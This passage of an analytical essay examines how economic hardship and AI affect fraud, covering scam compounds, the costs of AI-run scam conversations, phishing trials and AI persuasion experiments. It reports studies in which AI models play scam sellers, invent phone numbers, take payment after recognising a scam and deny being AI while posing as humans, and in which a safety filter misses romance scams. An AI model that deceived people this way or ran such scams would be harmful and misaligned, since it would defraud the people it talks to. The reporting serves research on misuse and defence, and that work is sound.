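The elasticity was 3.4 for Consumer Sentinel as a whole, so a 5 per cent fall in employment would mean about 16 per cent fewer complaints about local companies. It was 14.6 for complaints to the CFPB, which implies a fall of more than half. It is hard to believe that the number of people turning to crime would change that much. The fall more likely reflects lenders and debt collectors doing less business, since a firm with fewer customers also has fewer who complain. For complaints made directly to the FTC, the elasticity was slightly negative, at −0.6.

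Money transfers showed the opposite pattern. For these, Raval and Rosenbaum knew where someone had collected the money, which they consider a better guide to the fraudster's location than the address a victim gives. In the data from 2012 onwards, the elasticity of complaints with respect to employment was −4.3, so a 5 per cent fall in an area's employment would raise complaints about transfers to that area by about 25 per cent. The older records, which came from a single company, showed no clear relation.

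Raval and Rosenbaum suggest that some frauds grow alongside legitimate business while others replace it when jobs disappear. The person who collects a transfer may be a money mule rather than the organiser, so a rise in transfers collected in areas with fewer jobs could mean that fraudsters find it easier to recruit mules there.

Unemployment can also take away the means to commit fraud. Stealing customer data or falsifying invoices requires access to a company's systems, which employees usually lose when they leave. In their 2011 paper, Levi and Smith argue that the greater risk comes from people who still have jobs but fear losing them. Companies that cut their compliance staff in a downturn make such fraud easier. Levi and Smith report in their 2021 study that British police noticed fewer calls from fake Microsoft engineers when call centres suddenly sent workers home during the pandemic.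 The police's explanation was that rogue staff had been making the calls from those centres.

Many fraudsters work far from their victims, so employment in American cities is a poor guide to how many fraudsters there are. *Fraud Across Borders* (Grosz and Raval, 2022) used complaint data to estimate fraud rates by country and found higher rates in countries with lower output per person and weaker regulatory institutions. This is a comparison between countries, so it does not show that fraud rises when a particular country becomes poorer. The pattern is consistent with people being more likely to take up fraud when they have fewer legal ways to earn money and less chance of being punished.

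Criminal groups in Southeast Asia have exploited joblessness to recruit forced labour. They advertise well-paid work in customer service or technology, often in another country, and take those who accept to guarded compounds. There they confiscate the recruits' passports and use threats and violence to make them run romance and investment scams. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Office cited credible estimates of at least 120,000 people held this way in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Many were well educated and spoke several languages.

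COVID-19 helped these operations grow. Border closures emptied the region's casinos, and some of their operators moved into online fraud. The pandemic also left many migrants stranded without work and willing to consider offers they might otherwise have refused. Fake job offers can therefore be used both to take money from job seekers in one country and to recruit labour for defrauding people in another.

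An economic shock in Asia or Africa can therefore increase exposure to fraud in Europe or North America, even when employment there is high. If the compounds gained 1,000 workers who each contacted 50 strangers a day, people elsewhere would receive 50,000 more approaches a day. A recovery might not reverse the increase, because the recruits cannot leave when better jobs become available.

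## What AI changes in the cost and success of fraud

Scam compounds need workers because somebody has to write the messages. If AI writes them, a fraudster can contact more people without recruiting anyone.

AI could increase losses by making each conversation cheaper or more persuasive. Cheaper conversations raise exposure because fraudsters can afford more of them, while more persuasive ones raise susceptibility. Either can happen without the other. If AI were only as persuasive as a human fraudster but cost a hundredth as much, an experiment comparing the two would find no difference in success, yet the total amount of fraud could grow a great deal.

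### How fraudsters use AI at each stage

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-investment scams, including 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. In these scams, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then recommends a fake investment platform. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

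To find targets, operators message strangers in bulk and ask those who reply about their jobs, families, daily routines and investment experience. The team then decides whom to pursue. AI can gather some of this information before anyone makes contact. *ScamGPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson) lists target selection and background research among AI's uses. Fraudsters can use the results for spear phishing, sending fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that AI wrote from people's public social media data.

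At first contact, AI mainly helps fraudsters with language and volume. Those who write poor English can send fluent messages, and those who used to send one message to thousands of people can send each person a different one. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) points out that this variation weakens filters that look for known fraudulent text.

Building trust takes far more labour than taking the money. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on first contact and trust-building. Insiders described pasting a target's messages into ChatGPT to get a reply, or having it translate or polish their own drafts. Face-swapping software also let workers appear briefly on video as the person in the profile photos. A few operations were testing ways for one worker to hold several conversations at once, but no insider reported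 a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

The compounds still give the job of taking payment to their most skilled staff, who deal with victims' sudden doubts and manage the fake platform. Other fraudsters have used AI at this stage. Swartz and colleagues describe an employee of the design firm Arup who transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's executives. They also describe a fake kidnapping in which fraudsters cloned a relative's voice and took only $750, and argue that automation has made such small sums profitable to pursue.

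### Whether models will run a scam themselves

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether AI models would run a small scam on their own, including the request for payment. In this scam, common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, a seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security firm F-Secure, told ten models to play a seller with free patio furniture who wanted $70 for delivery, or $35 now and $35 on arrival. Her instructions never used the word "scam" and contained no tricks for getting around safeguards. Each model also played the buyer in its own conversations, in four versions from credulous to guarded.

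The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent). Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Meta's Muse Spark warned the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. The other eight models played the seller in almost every conversation, although Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to payment on delivery and took money in advance in only 25 of its 120 conversations.

The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and paid in 21 per cent of the conversations in which the model played the seller. The other three buyers paid in 87 to 92 per cent. Kimi K3 persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

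In 472 conversations, the seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam in its messages or reasoning, but in 133 of these it took the money anyway. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver".

These percentages don't show how many people would pay. Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. The same model played both seller and buyer, so a high payment rate could mean that the seller was persuasive or that the buyer was gullible.

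Nine months earlier, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) had reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Working at the UK's AI Security Institute, they asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. Each test had 12 questions that followed the crime from planning to expansion. An AI grader, which they had compared with human experts, scored the answers from 1 to 6 on how directly a criminal could use them.

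Of the 20,088 answers, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning that the answer contained ready-to-use material. For models retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5 per cent of answers scored 4 or more.

The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Mai and colleagues scored how much a model helped a human criminal, and a second score gave low marks to information that a web search would provide. With Squire's sellers, the models supplied labour rather than knowledge, writing messages about delivery times that anyone could have written. A model that gives fraudsters almost no useful advice can still do the work of their staff cheaply.

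The wording of the requests probably matters too. When Mai and colleagues gave an innocent reason for their questions instead of a criminal one, the average score for usable help rose by 0.86 points. Squire's instructions read like those for an ordinary but pushy sales job. Mai and colleagues also tested older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but found no clear tendency for newer or larger models to help more.

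Scams are even harder for safeguards to detect when they look like friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked them 300 times whether they were AI and never got an admission. The researchers also tested Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta offers to developers, on simulated conversations. It flagged 97.6 per cent of tax scams but correctly identified none of the 250 romance-investment scams, which looked like people getting to know each other.

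### What a conversation costs

Squire spent at most $18.12 to run both sides of all 1,200 conversations, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. A real fraudster would pay only for the seller's side. Four of the models cost less than half a cent per payment. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents per payment, largely because so few of its conversations led to one.

At these prices a scam can make money even if almost everyone refuses. If each conversation costs 1.5 cents and the fee is $35, the fraudster covers the cost of the model when about one conversation in 2,300 succeeds. With a worker who costs $2 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation, the cost per conversation is 33 cents and about one in 105 must succeed. Even if AI were no more persuasive than the worker, it would let the scam break even at about 1/22 of the success rate.

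Yet insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models. This may be because a romance-investment scam goes on for weeks, and the model has to process a record of the earlier messages each time it replies. Squire's buyers, by contrast, typically paid by the third exchange. The compounds also charge their captives inflated prices for basic amenities, which lowers the cost of keeping them. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids and falling AI prices to push the syndicates towards automation.

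Fraudsters also have to pay for more than the model. Insiders reported paying $70 to $100 for the identities behind some of their fake profiles. If a platform closed such an account after 100 conversations, the identity would add at least 70 cents per conversation, more than 40 times the cost of the model. Squire's scam would also need a listing that survives moderation and a way to collect the money. Once conversation costs almost nothing, accounts and payment channels are likely to limit the number of frauds more than labour does.

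### Whether AI persuades more people

In an early trial comparing AI with human experts, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants. When AI researched the recipients and wrote the emails, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails from human experts. Only 12 per cent clicked on the link in ordinary phishing emails.

The experts also reached 54 per cent, so the gap between 12 and 54 per cent probably reflects tailoring rather than anything special about AI. AI tailored the emails without taking up an expert's time. But each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference between AI and the experts.

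Heiding and Lermen later tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on a link. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. The trial had no control group and sent no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI did better or worse than a human fraudster. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicking on a link also doesn't mean that a person would go on to lose money.

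Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied how much tailoring matters when AI writes every phishing email. They asked 180 working Americans to rate eight emails each. The least tailored emails mentioned only the person's workplace, while the most tailored also used their name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project.

With each of the three increases in detail, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28 per cent. If 10 per cent said they would open the link in the least tailored email, about 19 per cent would say so for the most tailored. But wrong or vague details made people more suspicious. Participants also knew that every email was a simulated phishing message, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would respond to real emails.

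Gressel and colleagues compared AI with human operators over a much longer conversation. For a week, 22 people spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp, believing that both were human. One partner was an AI agent that paused before replying and made small typing mistakes. The other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partner persuaded 18 per cent. Participants also reported trusting the AI agent significantly more.

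This is the best evidence that AI can be more persuasive than a human operator, but only about six more people complied with the AI agent than with the human (ten against four). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI agent, but it could easily arise by chance if none of them did. The AI agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have found the productivity app more useful.

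The human operators had far less practice than a scammer who has done the job for months, which probably favoured the AI agent. The study required people to keep talking, so it doesn't show whether AI is better at holding the attention of a stranger who can stop replying. Participants also risked no money by installing an app.

### What complaints and company reports add

The evidence that AI lowers the cost of a conversation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes each one more successful. Complaint data cannot separate the two effects, but they roughly indicate how often victims notice AI. The 2025 edition of the FBI's report was the first to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The table compares the FBI's AI-related complaints with all complaints of the same kind.

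| Kind of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Hacked or imitated company email | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
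| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints to the FBI | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

These shares are almost certainly too low. Compounds in Southeast Asia run many of the investment scams, and every insider in the later interviews used ChatGPT daily, yet only 6 per cent of investment complaints mentioned AI. A victim may notice a badly faked video but is unlikely to notice that a chatbot translated a text message. The FBI also thinks that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

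The FBI describes the employment cases as ones in which job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network. The employment figure is therefore a poor measure of how often fake employers use AI to defraud people who have lost their jobs.

AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average of $20,700 for all complaints. Part of this difference reflects the type of fraud rather than the use of AI, because investment fraud causes very large losses and makes up a bigger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,100 for those related to AI and $118,500 overall, a gap of 22 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because larger criminal groups both steal more per victim and use more AI.

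The same problem affects industry figures showing higher profits for scam operations that buy AI tools. Successful operations have more money to spend on tools, so they might have earned more than others even without AI. A fairer comparison would follow the same operations before and after they adopted AI.

AARP reports that Americans aged 60 and over accounted for 39 per cent of AI-related losses ($352 million), close to their 37 per cent share of all losses reported to the FBI.

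The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 much higher, at $6.3 billion according to beSpacific, but this estimate adds little independent evidence because it too is roughly the FBI's figure multiplied by seven. The multiplication allows for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without realising the fraudster used AI.

AI companies can see more than victims do because they have access to conversations on their own systems. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. Such reports are good evidence of what criminals use AI for, such as the translation work in the Cambodian fake-job scheme, but weak evidence of how much AI adds to losses. A company can report only the accounts it detects, and it usually cannot see what victims paid. The reports also leave out fraudsters who run freely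 available models on their own computers.

### Whether AI can single out people in financial trouble

None of these experiments tested whether AI-written scams work better on people in financial trouble. Francia and colleagues recruited only people with jobs, and most of the participants in Gressel and colleagues' study had university degrees. Squire's buyers were not human, and Heiding and Lermen did not report their results by income.

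A suitable experiment would randomly assign AI-written and human-written messages to people with and without money problems. Suppose human-written messages fooled 2 per cent of people without money problems and 4 per cent of people with them, while AI-written messages fooled 3 and 6 per cent. AI would have increased the success rate by half in both groups, but it would have added twice as many victims per message among people with money problems, even without exploiting hardship in any special way.

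Swartz and colleagues argue that AI-enhanced scams prey on financial desperation, especially among gig workers and immigrants who lack a formal safety net. Their account of who is exposed is plausible, but they also say that research on AI and scams is at an early stage.

Fraudsters can find some people in financial trouble without AI, because many people announce layoffs publicly. AI could help them find others. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models infer personal details such as income, location and occupation from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time across all the details. But income is only a rough guide to financial trouble. Someone who recently lost a well-paid job may still write like a well-paid person unless they mention the layoff.

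Data brokers have long offered another way to find people short of money. In 2013, staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reported that brokers sold lists of consumers under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". A fraudster with such a list could now use AI to write a different loan offer for each person on it.

Fraudsters could use this information either to pursue people in financial trouble or to avoid them, depending on the scheme. The operators in the romance-investment scams dropped people of limited means, but someone selling fake debt relief would want to find them.

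## Whether hard times make people easier for AI to persuade

Political campaigns, investment firms and shops can use the same AI models as fraudsters. Researchers have tested how well these models argue far more thoroughly than they have tested AI-written scams, partly because it is easier to justify debating with volunteers than trying to defraud them. AI can clearly change people's opinions and some of their financial choices, but it is much less clear whether it does so more easily when people are short of money.

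### How far AI moves political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about politics. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later among the GPT-4o participants whom the researchers contacted again.

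The models persuaded best when they made a lot of factual claims. Those told to focus on providing information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given that basic instruction. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors may not have helped, because telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

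Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before real elections. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then compared the two groups' preferences on a 100-point scale. The groups differed by 2.9 points among 2,306 Americans in 2024, 10.0 among 1,530 Canadians in 2025 and 9.9 among 2,118 Poles in 2025. Because the AIs pushed the two groups in opposite directions, these gaps overstate the effect relative to Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people only about five points from their starting positions.

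The effect in the United States may have been smaller because most voters already had firm views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong initial opinion, those who talked to an AI in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. This suggests that if losing a job in a crisis weakens someone's attachment to a party, they may become as easy to persuade as people without a strong opinion on psychedelics.

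All these people had agreed to talk to an AI for a study. Outside a study, they could close the chat window. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard. But according to the methods for the American experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its instructions afterwards, which is closer to how a covert campaign would work.

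### Investments and purchases

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them discussed public policy, a third investments and a third health supplements. The researchers asked for ratings on a scale, but also gave people small sums to risk, because people can change a rating without losing any money.

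In the investment task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to an AI that was secretly promoting one of the funds. The researchers told the AI either to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, or to promote the fund without deceiving anyone. A control group instead read cards that favoured one fund. Afterwards, everyone divided the money again and chose whether to stake a real bonus of about $1 on their new plan.

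The policy and supplement tasks followed the same pattern. The table shows what share of the people who initially preferred the other fund switched to the promoted one, and what share of people put some of their bonus towards each purpose.

| Outcome | Read cards | AI pursuing a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
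| Gave up bonus to support a political cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gave up bonus for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The differences between the cards and the AI are statistically significant only in the two investment rows. The AI changed many people's choice of fund, had a smaller effect on what they did with real money, and sold hardly any extra supplements. The manipulative tactics added little to these results. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although the AI may have turned to them when it was already failing to persuade.

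Staking the bonus may have been a sensible choice. The bonus could double, stay the same or fall by half, so staking it made money on average if a gain was more than half as likely as a loss. The result shows that AI can influence investors, but not that it leads them into bad investments. Because only a dollar was at stake, it also doesn't show how people would treat their redundancy pay.

### What personalisation adds

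Someone who wants to exploit hardship could give an AI details of each person's situation. Two of the experiments compared AI conversations with and without such personal information, and a third study compared the AI under both conditions with human debaters.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) paired 820 people with a human or GPT-4 for a short online debate. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

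| Study | Information the AI received | What personalisation added |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and the reasons for them; in some versions also age, education, party and other details | 0.43 points on a 100-point scale |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | The participant's preferences and views | 1.6 points out of 9.9, not statistically significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | Odds of winning agreement were 82% higher than for a human opponent with the facts, and about 21% higher without them |
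| Akbulut and colleagues | None | Not tested |

Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is by far the most precise. They tried three ways of personalising the conversation, and none added more than one point. By comparison, a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one. The Polish result is compatible with theirs, but also with a much larger benefit, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6.

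Salvi and colleagues' result appears to contradict this. Dividing the two odds suggests that the personal facts raised GPT-4's odds of success by about half. The estimate is rough because GPT-4's advantage over humans when it lacked those facts was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.31). The formats also differed. An AI has little opportunity to learn about its opponent in a timed debate, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations even a model with no profile could adapt to what participants wrote. Their 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of a profile in conversations that were already partly personalized.

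*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, also describes mixed results. It argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best, since a persuader who has personal information can always ignore it. None of the profiles in the table included debts, rent arrears or a recent layoff. Mentioning someone's age may add little to an argument about tax, but an offer of work could be much more persuasive if it arrives the day after a layoff. The small effect in political debate doesn't rule that out.

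AI also doesn't need a profile of its target to compete with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. If AI can outperform them in text conversations, a campaign can gain a lot from automation without knowing who is in financial trouble.

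### How crises change votes

The belief that people in hardship are easy to persuade draws heavily on history, especially Germany in the 1930s. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examined more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After financial crises, governments' majorities shrank and far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30 per cent on average, which would take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13 per cent.

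These effects did not follow ordinary recessions or severe economic shocks that began outside the financial system, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by DeLong (2015) in *Must-Read*. Those downturns also cost people their jobs and savings, which weakens the idea that hardship itself makes people persuadable. Financial crises may differ because they seem to be someone's fault. Voters who watch a government rescue banks may feel a resentment that a drought or a rise in oil prices would not cause.

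In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) studied the German banking crisis of 1931. They found that the Nazi vote rose more in cities whose firms depended on Danatbank, the bank at the centre of the crisis, and that the effect was stronger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism. An earlier version of the paper compared Danatbank with another large bank that failed. Both failures reduced local incomes, but only ties to Danatbank, whose head was Jewish, strongly predicted Nazi voting.

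If lost income alone had been enough to drive people to the Nazis, both failures should have increased the Nazi vote. The difference suggests that hardship helped the Nazis most where events seemed to confirm their propaganda, which blamed Jews for the crisis. This is the best historical evidence that a shock can make a particular message more effective, but it is indirect because the researchers observed votes, not who had heard the propaganda.

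*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring persuasion by comparing places with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, radio helped the Nazis.

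The effect also depended on what listeners already believed. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places where anti-Semitism had long been common, and they reduced support for the Nazis' message where it had been rare. A general weakness for propaganda would not explain these opposite reactions to the same broadcasts. The radio study also cannot show whether hardship strengthened the effect of propaganda, because it has no comparison with listeners in a prosperous Germany.

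### Why changed votes are weak evidence of persuadability

Someone has become easier to persuade if a message now changes their mind more than it would have before. An election result cannot show this, because it combines the effect of the message with everything else that has changed. For example, if a party ran the same campaign before and after a crisis and won 15 per cent of the vote afterwards, that share could include votes it gained for reasons other than the campaign.

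| | Before the crisis | After, if views changed | After, if persuadability changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support without the campaign | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Support with the campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Effect of the campaign | 2 points | 2 points | 5 points |

The election result is the same in the last two columns. In one, the crisis gave people new reasons to support the party, and the campaign worked no better than before. In the other, the crisis made the campaign two and a half times as effective. Researchers could tell which had happened only by comparing people who saw the campaign with similar people who did not.

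A crisis can change people's views in many ways without making them easier to persuade. A worker who loses her job has more to gain from generous unemployment benefits, so she may vote for them without hearing a speech. Her neighbour may want to punish the government for the layoffs. The parties also change, and a new one that promises to cancel mortgage debts can win votes from people who would have supported the same promise years earlier if anyone had made it.

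After financial crises, governments lost support and the far right gained the most. That pattern fits grievance better than a general rise in persuadability, which should have made it easier for governments and moderate parties to win people over too. However, a government that presided over a crisis may simply have a harder case to make.

Hardship could even make people harder to persuade. Someone whose bank failed after officials called it safe has good reason to doubt the next official statement. The same distrust might make them more willing to listen to a politician or an online stranger who attacks the authorities, so its effect would depend on who was speaking. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more by it. A person who blames AI for losing their job might therefore resist a chatbot labelled as AI, but that distrust would not protect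 them from a chatbot posing as a human.

Comparisons between countries can mislead in the same way as election results. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants were more likely than Americans or Britons to commit money to a political cause or a supplement. But the comparison included the control groups, who had only read cards, so it reflects how willing people were to spend the money rather than how much the AI influenced them. It therefore doesn't show that people in a poorer country are easier to persuade.

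### The experiment that is missing

None of the four main AI studies directly answers the question. The profiles that Hackenburg and colleagues used included education but not income. Akbulut and colleagues asked people in the investment task about their financial knowledge and attitude to risk, but not about job loss or debt. Salvi and colleagues told some debaters whether their opponents had jobs, but their main results do not separate people who were out of work from everyone else.

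Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their exploratory analysis of who moved furthest included income among nearly twenty characteristics. In Canada, the strongest predictor was trust in AI, and in Poland it was age, with older people moving less. Income ranked lower in both countries, which is mild evidence against a large effect, but a person's usual income doesn't show whether they have just lost it.

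A better experiment would vary both money and persuasion. Researchers could work with a charity that already plans to give cash to people who have recently lost their jobs, and choose at random who receives a month's wages straight away and who receives them a few weeks later. Before the second group is paid, everyone would talk to an AI. For half of each group it would argue for a position, and for the other half it would chat about something unrelated. The quantity of interest is a difference between two effects:

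**Effect of hardship on persuadability = effect of the AI's argument on people still waiting for the money − its effect on people who have received it**

If the AI moved people who were waiting by 11 points and people who had been paid by 9, hardship would have added 2 points. If opinions varied about as much as in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, the researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each of the four groups, or 10,000 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than seven times that many people, but presumably most of them had not recently lost a job.

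The choice of topics would matter as much as the sample. The AI should argue for higher unemployment benefits with some people and for lower benefits with others. If hardship makes people more persuadable, both arguments should work better on those still waiting for money. If hardship only changes what they want, the argument for higher benefits should work better on them and the argument for lower benefits should work worse. A topic unrelated to money, such as wildlife protection, would show whether any effect extends beyond people's own troubles. It may not in fraud, where Anderson's over-indebted respondents were far more likely than others to fall for debt-related schemes, but not for fake prizes.

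The researchers should also include a financial choice, since people who change their opinion about benefits may still not hand over money. They could give each participant a small amount of real money and have the AI recommend either a good investment or a poor one. People who had become easier to persuade would follow both kinds of recommendation more often.

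## How hardship and AI combine in a threat model

No experiment has measured how hardship and AI together affect fraud. In a model of how fraudsters choose their targets, the combined effect depends on how hardship changes the number of people who would pay and the amount they could lose, and on how much AI lowers the cost of finding out who would pay.

### Whom a fraudster pursues

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of targets as a sorting problem. Some people are viable targets, which means that a fraudster who pursued them would get money. The rest take up time and yield nothing. The fraudster can't be sure who is who, but can rank people by how promising they look. The model has five quantities:

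- d is the share of the population who are viable targets.
- G is the fraudster's net gain from pursuing a viable target.
- C is the cost of pursuing someone who turns out not to be viable.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets whom the fraudster pursues.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the fraudster pursues.

**Expected return per person in the population = d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C**

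A fraudster who starts with the most promising people and works down the list finds fewer viable targets among each new batch. Pursuing a few more people brings in d × G times the increase in tp, and costs (1 − d) × C times the increase in fp. It pays to continue until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

**increase in tp ÷ increase in fp = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)**

The left-hand side is the slope of a curve that plots true positives against false positives. The slope falls as the fraudster works down the list, so the fraudster pursues more people when the right-hand side is smaller. A larger share of viable targets or a lower cost makes the right-hand side smaller, while a smaller gain makes it larger.

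By the same reasoning, if a false lead costs $20, someone with a 1 per cent chance of paying is worth pursuing only if the fraudster would gain more than $1,980. If a false lead costs $1, the gain only has to be more than $99. Having little money therefore gives people some protection from fraud, and AI can remove much of that protection by lowering the cost of false leads.

Being rich doesn't by itself make someone a viable target. Herley points out that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, yet attacking them is not a sure way to make money, because the fraudster has to be able to get the money out.

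The model also explains why fraudsters mention Nigeria in scam emails, although many people associate the country with scams. On one website that collected scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria. Sending the emails cost almost nothing, but dealing with the replies took a lot of work, so fraudsters benefited from putting off sceptics at the start. A more believable email would have attracted more victims but earned less, because more people would have replied and then backed out. If AI handles the replies, fraudsters have less reason to put sceptics off and can send the believable version.

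### A worked example

Suppose tp is the square root of fp, so a fraudster who pursues a quarter of the non-viable people also pursues half of the viable ones. This fraudster is fairly bad at sorting and would rank a viable person above a non-viable one only two times out of three.

At first, 1 per cent of people are viable, each viable person is worth $2,000 to the fraudster, and a false lead costs $20. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. The slope of the square-root curve is 1 ÷ (2 × tp), so the fraudster stops when tp reaches about 0.505, which means about 505 victims in a population of 100,000.

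Now suppose that an economic shock raises the viable share to 1.5 per cent and AI cuts the cost of a false lead to $1. All these numbers are invented, but $1 is not absurdly low, since it would cover the 1.5 cents that a conversation cost in Squire's tests and 70 cents for a fake identity.

| | Viable share | Cost of a false lead | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Victims | Compared with the start |
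|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | $20 | 51% | 26% | 505 | 1.0 |
| Shock only | 1.5% | $20 | 76% | 58% | 1,142 | 2.3 |
| AI only | 1% | $1 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.5% | $1 | 100% | 100% | 1,500 | 3.0 |

The shock raises the number of viable people by half but more than doubles the number of victims, because fraudsters also find it worthwhile to look further down the list. In one of Herley's examples, where a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, cutting the viable share from 10 to 1 per cent reduces the number of victims by a factor of almost 24.

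Together, the shock and AI would produce about 4.5 times as many victims as at the start if their effects multiplied, and 3.2 times as many if they added. The actual figure is only 3.0 because AI already makes it worthwhile to pursue everyone, so the shock cannot add more targets. The shock adds 637 victims without AI but only 500 with it.

This result depends on how far costs fall. In a scam with long conversations, a false lead might cost $200 and AI might only halve that. The number of victims would then be 51 with neither the shock nor AI, 114 with the shock, 101 with AI and 228 with both. The effects multiply exactly, and the shock adds twice as many victims with AI as without it. The romance-investment scams that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues may be closer to this case, since AI was helping the staff there and had not replaced them.

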